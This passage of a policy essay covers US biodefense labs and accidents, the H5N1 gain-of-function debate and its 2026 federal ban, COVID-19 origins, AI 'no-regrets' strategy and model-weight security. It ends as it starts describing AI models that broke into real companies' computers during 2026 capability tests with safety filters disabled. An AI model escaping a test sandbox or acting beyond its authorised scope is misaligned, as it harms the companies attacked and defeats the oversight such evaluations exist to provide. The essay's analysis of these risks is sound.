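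These figures seem to support the claim that the money would help against both attacks and natural outbreaks. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, also describe the programmes as covering epidemics and accidents as well as terrorism. But Sell and Watson classified programmes by their goals, so their figures reflect what officials intended rather than what the programmes achieved. Funding for the most general programmes was also falling. The 2014 request included $250 million for Project BioShield, a fund for buying drugs and vaccines against attacks, but would have left the hospital programme 46 percent below its 2006 level and support for state and local health departments 30 percent below its 2002 level.

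Much of the new research needed high-containment laboratories, which have special equipment and procedures to keep microbes from escaping. Biosafety level 3 (BSL-3) laboratories handle microbes such as anthrax and bird flu, and level 4 (BSL-4) laboratories handle microbes such as Ebola. *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a 2005 account by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, lists funding for 11 new laboratory complexes among at least 60 biodefense initiatives in three years. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) records the growth of these laboratories among organisations registered to handle microbes and toxins that the government lists as especially dangerous.

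| Registered with the main federal programme | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with BSL-3 laboratories | 150 | 242 |
| BSL-3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
| People approved to handle listed microbes and toxins | 8,335 | 10,365 |

The number of laboratories more than tripled, but the number of approved people rose by only 24 percent, so work with dangerous microbes probably grew less than the laboratory count suggests. This is especially likely since an organisation could count either a single room or a whole suite as one laboratory. For most of the previous 50 years, only two American organisations had BSL-4 laboratories. By June 2009, the country had seven operating BSL-4 laboratories and expected to have 13.

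### Who sent the anthrax?

In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefense institute in Maryland, as the sole perpetrator of the 2001 anthrax attacks. He had killed himself a few days earlier, so the case never went to trial. Investigators had matched the spores genetically to a flask in his charge, and they also cited his unexplained late nights in the laboratory. The Justice Department suggested that he feared his vaccine programme was failing and hoped an attack would revive it. Some of his colleagues never believed he did it. The FBI had earlier spent years investigating the wrong scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government later agreed to pay him $5.8 million.

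A National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the scientific evidence at the FBI's request and reported in February 2011. It agreed that the genetic findings were consistent with the flask being the source, but concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. This weakens the strongest physical evidence against Ivins, but the committee did not examine the rest of the FBI's case or judge whether he was guilty.

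The attack still probably depended on biological research, whoever carried it out. The letters contained the Ames strain, which was common in laboratories but rare in nature. If the FBI was right, the attacker worked in a biodefense programme and got the anthrax there. The government responded to the attack by building many more laboratories where an insider could do the same.

The government also tightened security. Since 2002, anyone who wants access to the listed microbes has needed an FBI check of criminal and other records. Such a check might not have stopped Ivins, who had no criminal record. Some laboratories added programmes to monitor their staff's reliability, but GAO found that nobody had evaluated how well the programmes worked.

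### Oversight and accidents

GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies and found that none was responsible for tracking all high-containment laboratories or assessing their combined risk. Several agencies had paid for new buildings based on their own needs. Laboratories had to register only if they handled listed microbes or toxins, so nobody knew how many BSL-3 laboratories the country had. GAO thought the lack of a plan was understandable just after the attacks, but less understandable after more than seven years.

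GAO also examined four incidents, including the Ivins case. In another, Texas A&M University failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in 2006. In a third, foot-and-mouth virus leaked from old drains at a research site in Pirbright, England, in 2007 and infected cattle on nearby farms. GAO concluded that laboratory accidents were rare and mostly came from human error or failures of management and equipment. Regulators relied partly on laboratories to report their own mistakes.

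In June 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. It then emerged that another CDC laboratory had accidentally contaminated a mild flu sample with the deadly H5N1 bird flu virus and sent it to a poultry laboratory. Government scientists near Washington also found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room. On 11 July the CDC stopped shipping its most hazardous materials, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army site in Utah had been sending out live anthrax by mistake. It eventually counted 575 shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors over about 12 years.

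Nobody is known to have fallen ill from the 2014 and 2015 incidents, but they are still worrying because the Army's mistake went unnoticed for so long at a site that specialised in this work. In *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories*, the Congressional Research Service asked whether more laboratories would mean more accidents and more opportunities for misuse. Both would increase unless each laboratory became safer as the number grew.

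Most of these laboratories, however, could not have started a pandemic. Anthrax and brucellosis do not normally spread from person to person, so accidents with them can kill laboratory workers or neighbours but would rarely harm anyone else. For the same reason, vaccines and drugs against anthrax do almost nothing to reduce pandemic risk. Much of the spending on biodefense alone therefore had little effect on that risk in either direction.

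### What biodefense contributed

*The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports that BioShield had added 11 products to the national stockpile by about 2014, though people still debated how far the project had succeeded. One product, Jynneos, later proved useful in a natural epidemic. The government had supported it as a safer smallpox vaccine, but it also protects against mpox, a related disease. Most studies of American patients in the global mpox outbreak of 2022 estimated that two doses prevented between two thirds and nine tenths of cases. But the government had let some 20 million doses expire without replacing them, and had only about 2,400 ready to use when the outbreak began.

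Biodefense money also supported work on Ebola. The Defense Department helped pay for trials of a vaccine that Canadian government scientists invented. Health workers gave it to more than 300,000 people during the Congolese epidemic of 2018–2020. Army scientists tested the antiviral remdesivir against Ebola before doctors used it to treat Covid-19. It shortened recovery in Covid-19 patients but had at most a small effect on deaths. *Multi-pathogen and combination vaccines for biodefense pathogens*, a 2026 review, argues that vaccines against likely biological weapons are also useful in public health.

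Other benefits extended beyond a single disease. *The Role of Genomics in the Identification, Prediction, and Prevention* credits biodefense funding with helping scientists sequence representatives of most major human, animal and plant pathogens. State health departments used preparedness money to build laboratories that could diagnose dangerous infections. In 1998, 12 of the 38 states that answered a survey had a biosafety level 3 public health laboratory. By March 2009, all 50 states did.

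These benefits probably reduced the harm from outbreaks more than the ordinary biodefense laboratories increased it. It is much harder to say whether they justified almost $79 billion. A government that cared mainly about natural epidemics would have spent less on anthrax and more on the hospitals and health departments whose funding was shrinking by 2014.

### The bird flu experiments

H5N1 flu was often fatal in people but rarely spread between them. In 2011 two teams made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both.

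In December 2011 a federal advisory board asked journals to leave out important details of the studies. It withdrew this request in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, though it approved Fouchier's by only 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared within three months. Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers had agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it after a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

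Supporters expected three benefits. Veterinary and health officials could watch for the same genetic changes in wild viruses and act before a pandemic began. Vaccine makers could check whether their products would work against a version that spread easily. Governments would know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, which some virologists had doubted.

The experiments settled that last question, at least for ferrets. They also contributed to surveillance. In 2012 the CDC published an inventory of genetic changes to look for in H5N1, and the agency still considers such changes when it assesses the risk from new flu viruses. But a mutation that matters in one strain may have little effect in another, and the inventory helps only if someone is collecting samples. H5N1 had probably spread among American dairy cattle for several months before officials identified it there in March 2024.

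The contribution to vaccines is less clear. The United States licensed an H5N1 vaccine in 2007, four years before the experiments, and officials choose vaccine strains mainly from circulating viruses. Supporters say the findings help officials decide which of those strains to make vaccines for first. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that the research prevented or shortened an outbreak.

The epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argue in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that research endangering human life is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh the risks and scientists cannot get them more safely. They borrow this rule from the Nuremberg Code, which governs experiments on people. *Gain-of-Function Research*, a 2016 ethical analysis, explains that a dangerous experiment should therefore be compared with safer research, not with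 doing nothing. For example, if a study of natural flu samples would provide 80 percent of the useful information, only the remaining 20 percent counts in favour of the dangerous experiment. Defenders of such experiments reply that safer studies cannot show whether a whole virus will spread, so the missing information may be the most important.

### Why the risk estimates differ

Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, published the best-known estimate of the danger in December 2014. They started with the safety record of American BSL-3 laboratories, which implied about a 0.2 percent chance each year that someone in a given laboratory would become infected. They then used studies of how flu spreads to estimate that an infected worker would start a pandemic between 5 and 60 percent of the time. Multiplying the two gives

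$$0.002 \times 0.05 = 0.0001 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.002 \times 0.6 \approx 0.001$$

This means that each year of such work at one laboratory has between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. They thought a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, and put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Both ends of that expected range assume the higher chance of a pandemic. With the lower chance and the lower death toll, the expected toll would be 200 deaths per laboratory-year.

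Fouchier replied in 2015 that the general record did not apply to his laboratory. His staff worked with extra barriers, had received H5N1 vaccine and would have gone into quarantine after an accident. He lowered his risk estimate for each protection and concluded that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory less than once in about 33 billion years.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
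| Starting point | Infections in all American BSL-3 laboratories | Risk to trained staff in his own laboratory |
| Extra safeguards | No special allowance | A large reduction for each one |
| Human error | Included in the historical record | Mostly caught by another safeguard |
| The virus | Could be as deadly as H5N1 in people | May be less dangerous in people than in ferrets |

Fouchier was right that the American record was a poor match, since the infections in it came mostly from bacteria and none spread to other people. But his own figure is much less believable, because it assumes his safeguards would fail independently, the same mistake engineers made about the radar links at Thule. After a mix-up like the CDC's contaminated flu sample, workers who think they are handling a mild virus have no reason to use any of the protections meant for a deadly one.

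Infections have also spread from laboratories. In 2004 two researchers in Beijing caught SARS at work, and the resulting outbreak infected seven other people and killed one. The H1N1 flu that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to strains from the 1950s that most experts think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. These cases involved older safety practices, but they are hard to reconcile with Fouchier's estimate, which implies a wait of billions of years. The true risk in a careful laboratory is probably below Lipsitch and Inglesby's range and far above Fouchier's estimate.

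Whether the research is worthwhile also depends on its benefits. Suppose natural flu pandemics kill an average of 300,000 people a year, equivalent to a 3 percent annual chance of one that kills 10 million. An experiment expected to cause 2,000 deaths would have to prevent about 0.7 percent of a year's natural pandemic deaths to break even. An experiment expected to cause 200 deaths would have to prevent 0.07 percent, and no benefit from flu research could justify one expected to cause 1.4 million. Since the bird flu experiments have shown only modest practical benefits, even the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is a strong argument against repeating them.

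### From a funding pause to a ban

The US government was slow to regulate this work. According to *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2016), the federal advisory board approved a framework in June 2007 for overseeing research that others could misuse, but the government did not adopt a policy until almost five years later, when the H5N1 papers forced it to act.

In October 2014, three months after the CDC accidents became public, the government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The Zika article warned that a long pause might stop important work or drive it elsewhere. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department introduced a review system. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the system covered viruses that scientists had made more transmissible or virulent and that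 were likely to spread widely and cause serious illness, but not viruses found in nature, however dangerous.

Only a few projects went through the new reviews, and the department did not name the reviewers. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) recommended publishing each review before the work began and requiring senior officials to approve it. In May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy that combined the separate rules for enhanced viruses and for other research open to misuse. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days.

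The replacement policy arrived more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of making a microbe more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could seriously harm society. These include making the microbe spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and re-creating an extinct microbe. Research that might have such results can go ahead only after an independent panel confirms that it falls outside the ban. Scientists must report an unexpected dangerous result within 24 hours, and those who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

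In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called this the first explicit prohibition on such work. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed these experiments, welcomed the ban. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he interprets it as covering studies like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

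The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories were so broad that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer wanted the government to spend more on safe facilities and training instead. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar worries among infectious disease experts. Their concern about the wording is reasonable, because changing which animals a virus can infect is one of the seven results, and researchers sometimes need to do that to test a vaccine. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, and the condition about serious harm should exclude many routine studies, but a cautious university may still stop some of them.

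The ban also has gaps. It covers only federally funded research, although universities that receive federal money must report similar research funded by others. Private companies without federal grants are encouraged to follow the rules, but requiring them to do so would take new legislation. Purely computational work is mostly exempt, though the White House plans to monitor developments that combine biology and AI.

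Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to send institutions their guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the new system is ready. In August, NIH separately published draft safety rules for research with any biological hazard, not only genetically altered organisms, and took comments until 19 October (NIH, 2026).

### The origin of Covid-19

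Covid-19 made these arguments much more urgent, because the virus first appeared in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether people caught it from animals or through research.

Many of the earliest known COVID-19 patients had worked at, visited or lived near the Huanan market, which sold live wild mammals. Investigators found traces of the virus in the part of the market that sold these animals, along with genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. The SARS outbreak of 2002–2003 probably began through the wildlife trade as well. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market. Chinese officials collected most of the samples after closing it, and infected shoppers could have left the virus there. Doctors may also have missed early patients elsewhere because they were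 looking for people with a link to the market.

Supporters of the laboratory-origin theory point out that the Wuhan Institute of Virology kept many bat coronaviruses and studied some of them at biosafety levels that critics considered too low. In 2018 the institute joined a grant proposal to alter such viruses in a way that could have produced an unusual feature of the pandemic virus. The US defence research agency rejected the proposal, and there is no evidence that anyone did the work. China has withheld records that could help establish the virus's origin, but this does not prove that an accident happened. No one has shown that the institute had the virus, or a close enough relative, before the pandemic. NIH had funded some of the institute's earlier coronavirus research, but the viruses in that research were too different from the pandemic virus to have been its source.

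In 2023, four US intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin for COVID-19 with low confidence. The Energy Department favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence, and the FBI did so with moderate confidence. In January 2025, the CIA also favoured a laboratory origin, with low confidence. In June 2025, a WHO expert group reported that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin, but that the group could not rule out a laboratory accident without information China had refused to share.

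Governments can act before they know how the COVID-19 pandemic began. WHO estimates that it caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years. If there is a 10 percent chance that research caused the pandemic, the expected loss is 1.5 million lives, which would justify substantial spending on laboratory safety. The case for a ban limited to gain-of-function experiments is weaker, because a scientist could have caught an unaltered virus while collecting samples from bats or handling them in a laboratory. Preventing that would require better protection for fieldworkers and stricter containment for newly discovered viruses.

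## Which AI measures are called no-regrets, and on what grounds?

AI strategists, like climate officials in 1989, must recommend something before anyone knows how large the danger is. In 2025 and 2026 several of them published lists of measures that they expected to be useful however AI develops. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) calls its measures "no-regret steps", while others call theirs "robust". The lists overlap a good deal, but the strategists relied mostly on judgement and differed widely in what they compared the measures with.

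### Eight possible worlds

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, starts with three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, meaning systems that far outpace humans and can improve themselves, or will it stall for a long time? Will rivals find breakthroughs easy to copy? Is China racing to build the most advanced systems? Each question has two answers, which gives eight possible worlds, and the essay gives Washington advice for each. Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025.

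| World | Superintelligence | Copying | China racing | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Yes | Mobilise industry, guard models and data centres, perhaps agree on restraint |
| Two | Yes | Hard | No | Protect the lead and slow down for safety |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Yes | Build defences while keeping up |
| Four | Yes | Easy | No | Use a short lead to strengthen defences |
| Five | No | Hard | Yes | Adopt AI widely and sell it abroad |
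| Six | No | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| Seven | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems before Chinese ones |
| Eight | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the default |

Sullivan and Feldman expect a few priorities to hold across most of these worlds: computing power and the energy to run it, robotics and manufacturing, basic research, talent, risk management, the spread of American systems abroad, and alliances. They say officials should then choose the world they think most likely and test each policy against it. Officials should also ask which policies would work in other worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if they had guessed wrong.

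That last question is close to the decision theorist's idea of regret. Sullivan and Feldman apply it to export controls on advanced chips, which slow China down in most worlds but might in extreme cases hurt American companies in World Seven. They apply it less carefully to computing power. More computing power would speed up AI progress, which could be a disaster if nobody can control the result. They discuss loss of control as a risk, but suggest adding an axis for beneficial or dangerous superintelligence only if superintelligence comes within reach. Without that axis, building more data centres is not a mistake in any world in the matrix.

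The matrix also treats China's strategy as fixed, although the essay acknowledges that American choices could change it. If the United States reached superintelligence first, China "would likely flip into racing mode overnight". An American policy designed for World Two could therefore move the country into World One. Officials would need to estimate how likely this is before calling the policy safe.

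### Twenty options for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a more explicit procedure. *AI Preparedness*, by Janků, Bogerd and colleagues, started with more than 40 policies, drawn largely from CFG's earlier research, and tested them against five scenarios: AI progress levels off, a few companies dominate, the United States and China race, a serious incident leads to international cooperation, or AI systems automate their own improvement. Evaluators judged each policy's urgency, political prospects, difficulty and performance across the scenarios. They also recorded their confidence in each policy and voted for their ten favourites. This process narrowed the list to 20 policies.

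Six of the twenty concern Europe's economy: a unified capital market, AI experts in government at near-industry pay, zones with faster permits for data centres, agile research agencies, a common set of company rules, and tax systems that can cope if AI replaces workers. Seven concern security and independence, including AI-powered cyber defence, a high-security data centre, research on making models harder to misuse, and less reliance on foreign energy and materials. The other seven, aimed at influence abroad, include safety research, simpler EU rules, partnerships with countries such as Japan and Canada, a joint laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, and technology for checking whether countries keep AI agreements.

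This procedure mainly compares policies with each other. The evaluators preferred the twenty selected policies to the others on the longlist, but this does not establish how much any of them would gain over doing nothing. CFG did look for harm, marking a policy as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw significant downside risks in particular scenarios. This check is useful, but it would miss a danger that only two evaluators noticed. The scenarios include rivalry, especially the race between the United States and China, but the evaluators did not calculate how rivals would respond to each policy.

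Ten of the options are not specific to AI. Europe might well benefit from a unified capital market, for example, even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, as the no-regrets test requires. But uncertainty about AI adds little to the case for such a market, and the main question is why governments have not created one already. CFG itself rates the political prospects as low and the difficulty as high.

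CFG also warns governments against choosing only the options they like, because missing parts undermine the whole. This weakens the claim that each option is robust. If each of the twenty had an independent 90 percent chance of adoption, the chance of getting all of them would be about 12 percent. A measure that needs 19 others to succeed therefore depends on European politics, however well it performs across the AI scenarios.

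### Preparing too early or too late

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, April 2026) presents a different kind of argument, based on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. AGI means systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The paper discusses the common claim that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, an unprepared government could face dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s would only have paid for staff and testing facilities sooner than necessary.

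They also give the case against this claim. Rules written too early can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and can discourage research whose lost benefits nobody will count. Supporters can also make almost any spending look justified by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Critics found the same weakness in the insurance argument for climate policy.

Sarma and colleagues separate policies that depend on when AGI arrives from those that don't. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, while waiting to help displaced workers makes sense only if it is distant. Whenever AGI arrives, they think governments should invest in technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums for international coordination. They also recommend that AI companies pay for safety research and evaluation, and that research funders pay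 for better forecasting. They think evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research are especially valuable when countries coordinate them.

Most of these investments help officials learn about AI, so their value depends on whether anyone will act on what they learn. Climate research had the same problem under a permanent no-regrets rule. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on difficult tests, but no single milestone has dramatically changed policy. They therefore advise against automatic responses to such milestones, because nobody can specify the right response far in advance. Their advice is reasonable, but it leaves officials free to keep monitoring AI without acting.

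They also concede that in one of their own scenarios, the one with the shortest credible timelines, many of their investments would not mature in time. A government would then have spent the money for little benefit. The spending might still be a good gamble, but that would make it a low-regret measure rather than a no-regrets one.

Mazarr and Agachi instead surveyed existing AI strategy documents, identified the main difficulties in writing a national strategy, and described six archetypal strategies. They end with several no-regret steps that could form the basis of a comprehensive strategy. Comparing strategies helps to find measures they share, but a measure common to every strategy can still do badly in some scenarios. For example, all six strategies might need more data centres, and the money spent on them would be wasted if AI progress stalled.

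### Ideas borrowed from nuclear strategy and civil defence

During the Cold War, a country that could survive a nuclear attack and still retaliate had less reason to fire first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply this idea to the race for AGI. They want the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and to develop defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. This strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. They compare it with an all-out race, in which each side believes that coming second would mean permanent defeat.

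This strategy is designed to change how rivals behave, unlike a list of measures chosen without regard to them. It should work best for purely defensive measures, such as backup power for data centres. Defences against enemy weapons are riskier, because a country that can defeat its rival's forces may look as though it is preparing to attack. Critics of American civil defence argued that evacuating cities could give the same impression.

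In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects frequent AI accidents well short of catastrophe, partly because companies are adding unpredictable software to already complicated systems. He argues that countries should therefore compete for the largest net benefit, after subtracting the damage from accidents. For example, one country might gain 100 a year from advanced AI and lose 40 to accidents, while a second starts two years later with the same annual gain but loses only 20. The second would catch up eight years after the first started, when both would have accumulated a net benefit of 480.

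The invented example assumes that the first country's lead does not grow. In World One, that lead might grow so large that the slower country would never catch up. Jackson limits his claim to futures between extreme abundance and catastrophe. His four scenarios all assume that AI brings large benefits and vary only the type and scale of its risks, so they don't test whether resilience would be worth its cost if AI proved disappointing, or whether companies would deploy riskier systems because they expected to recover quickly.

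Jackson draws on civil defence and on American preparations for terrorism after 2001, and wants individuals, firms and local governments to contribute. The civil defence record supports some of this approach. A hospital that can operate for a day without its software resembles a fallout shelter stocked in peacetime. A plan to disconnect a country's networks during a confrontation is closer to crisis relocation, the evacuation of cities when war seems likely, because a rival might think the country was preparing to launch a cyberattack.

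### The measures that recur

Other groups have published similar lists. America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* calls for AI experts in government, up-to-date knowledge of what AI systems can do, and independent testing. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a later brief for the institute, attributes the shortage of experts to pay caps, slow hiring and rules on selling shares, and proposes a part-time reserve of technical staff. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that officials should prepare for disruptive events without waiting for an agreed forecast.

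RAND has also rehearsed AI crises with invited participants. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise about a robot insurgency, in which the priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before the crisis. *Radical Optionality* recommends reporting rules and whistleblower protections, among other steps to increase governments' capacity to regulate.

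| Measure | Who recommends it | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in government | Sarma and colleagues, CFG, America First Policy Institute, Mahmood | They favour their former employers |
| Testing AI systems | Sarma and colleagues, America First Policy Institute | A test causes harm outside the laboratory |
| Tracking AI progress | Sarma and colleagues, Sullivan and Feldman, America First Policy Institute | Nobody acts on the findings |
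| Safety research | Sarma and colleagues, CFG | The results also make AI more capable |
| Resilience to attacks and accidents | CFG, Jackson, Frelinger and Mueller, Smith and colleagues | Companies take greater risks |
| Plans for an AI crisis | Sullivan and Feldman, Chorev and Predd, Smith and colleagues | The plans suit the wrong crisis |
| International coordination | Sarma and colleagues, CFG, Sullivan and Feldman, *Radical Optionality* | Partners withdraw when relations worsen |
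| Data centres and computing power | Sarma and colleagues, CFG, Sullivan and Feldman | Rivals speed up too |

Hiring AI experts into government is one of the stronger candidates for a no-regrets measure. Even if AI progress stalls, a government needs people who understand AI to buy ordinary software sensibly, and rivals are unlikely to feel threatened by a few hundred new civil servants. The main drawback is that those people would otherwise be doing useful work elsewhere.

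Expanding computing power appears on several lists of no-regrets measures, but the case for calling it that is weaker. CFG wants more computing power in order to strengthen Europe, and Sullivan and Feldman want more in order to keep the United States ahead of China. Europe and the United States can both become richer by building data centres, but part of any country's gain in relative power is another's loss. A measure can therefore be no-regrets for each country separately and still speed up the race between them.

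### How much is agreement worth?

Suppose each of six strategists recommends 70 percent of good measures and 30 percent of bad ones. A reader who thought a measure equally likely to be good or bad should be 70 percent confident that it is good after one recommendation, and more than 99 percent confident after six independent ones. But if five of the strategists followed the first, the reader should still be only 70 percent confident after all six.

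The AI lists fall somewhere between these cases. Many come from RAND, where the researchers read and help one another. For example, Joel Predd co-wrote two works on crisis preparation in the table, and Sarma and colleagues thank him and Jackson for feedback. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies can make the same errors because they share social networks and incentives. The warning also applies to strategists. In addition, language models wrote most of the first draft of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which human researchers then checked and revised. Models trained on earlier proposals may well repeat the assumptions behind them.

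Agreement across political camps is better evidence. Sullivan served under President Biden, while people who had worked for President Trump founded the America First Policy Institute. Both want the government to follow AI progress closely. But both also assume that it will use what it learns responsibly, and their agreement is weak evidence if that assumption is wrong.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on aims. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs arrangements in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival states to build those arrangements. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese version of the paper for Fudan University in Shanghai, highlights the idea that the United States and China both want to avoid futures in which they can no longer determine their own course.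 This is a sensible starting point for talks, but it doesn't settle which measures to take, because two governments can share that aim and still disagree about whether export controls protect or threaten it.

One remedy for shared assumptions is to choose scenarios that differ as much as possible. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) objects that existing plans each examine one class of AI danger in depth and neglect the others. It proposes using a wide range of detailed scenarios to identify what a government must be able to do, rather than planning around the most likely forecast. This would probably catch some omissions, though someone still has to think of each danger.

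### Could strategists calculate the regret?

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds a good policy for each of 100 models of the climate and economy, then uses Savage's minimax-regret rule to choose among those policies. This approach favoured faster emissions cuts, so a robust policy need not be modest.

AI strategists have no comparable collection of tested models, and precise figures based on guesses could mislead officials. But authors who drew up even a rough payoff table would have to include a stronger alternative and a scenario in which their measure fails. Game theory can help them account for how rivals would react. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) analyzes several mathematical games about the race to AGI and finds that adding shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control,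 could create conditions for cooperation. Such models depend on the payoffs their author chooses, but readers can at least see those payoffs and try others.

Exercises can also reveal unwelcome reactions. In the "Two Moonshots" exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants discussed options that might help American AI companies but could make a crisis with China less stable. How seriously they took these options depended on how large an advantage they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain.

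### Would securing model weights pass the test?

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it, and may be able to remove its safeguards. Protecting weights therefore seems like a no-regrets measure. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and stealing weights is an obvious way to get it.

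The full cost depends on which thieves a company wants to stop. In 2024 a RAND team led by Sella Nevo defined five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most capable states. Basic protection, such as limiting who can copy the files, costs little, and a company would want it anyway to protect its investment. Stopping a leading intelligence agency could mean isolating computers from outside networks and slowing down the researchers who use them, a loss that a security budget would not include.

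Suppose strong protection for a model's weights costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of theft from 20 to 10 percent. If a theft would do $50 billion of damage, the expected benefit is $5 billion, for a net gain of $4 billion. But if a rival would soon match the model without stealing it, the theft might do only $5 billion of damage. The expected benefit would then be $500 million, for a net loss of $500 million. Sullivan and Feldman recommend guarding weights in Worlds One and Two but write that in World Seven "secrecy would offer little return", and that sharing safe models widely may work better.

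Which world arrives depends partly on the security itself, since theft is one way to copy a model. Developers can also use distillation, training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one, and securing the weights does not prevent this. Securing them also does not help if the danger comes from the model's owner. In that case, tight secrecy would leave fewer people able to notice and report the misuse.

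Better security may also provoke rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to answer a rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage. A government that can no longer get into a laboratory's computers might attack its power supply instead. In the example, a 10-point rise in the chance of a $40 billion attack would cancel the $4 billion gain. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr worries about what the United States or China might do if it thought the other was close to superintelligence, and proposes mutual restraint and resilience. Strong secrecy could make such fears harder to calm. But nobody has shown that better security would provoke an attack, and weak security would leave the same models open to criminals.

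The opportunity cost is mostly engineers' time. Engineers who can keep out a foreign intelligence service could instead protect hospitals and power grids, which would be a better use of their time if copying is easy. The opportunity cost of basic protection is lower, because many more people can provide it.

Protection against ordinary criminals therefore comes close to being a no-regrets measure. Protection against leading states is insurance, and is worth having if a theft would give a rival something it could not soon build for itself. Even then, a company under pressure to move quickly may adopt the rules but leave the weights exposed, as Strategic Air Command installed locks but left the codes with the crews. A government that requires strong security should test it by hiring outsiders to try to steal the weights.

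## Can AI safety testing and research add to the risk?

Most AI plans include dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful, such as breaking into computer systems. They also include alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend. Both may add to the risk, although they look like no-regrets measures because understanding and controlling a model should help however fast AI advances. In 2026, several models broke into real companies' computers during tests. Critics also argue that some alignment research has made AI more capable and so brought the danger closer.

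### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated computers without direct internet access. To measure everything the models could do, it also switched off the filters that stop customers from using its products for hacking.

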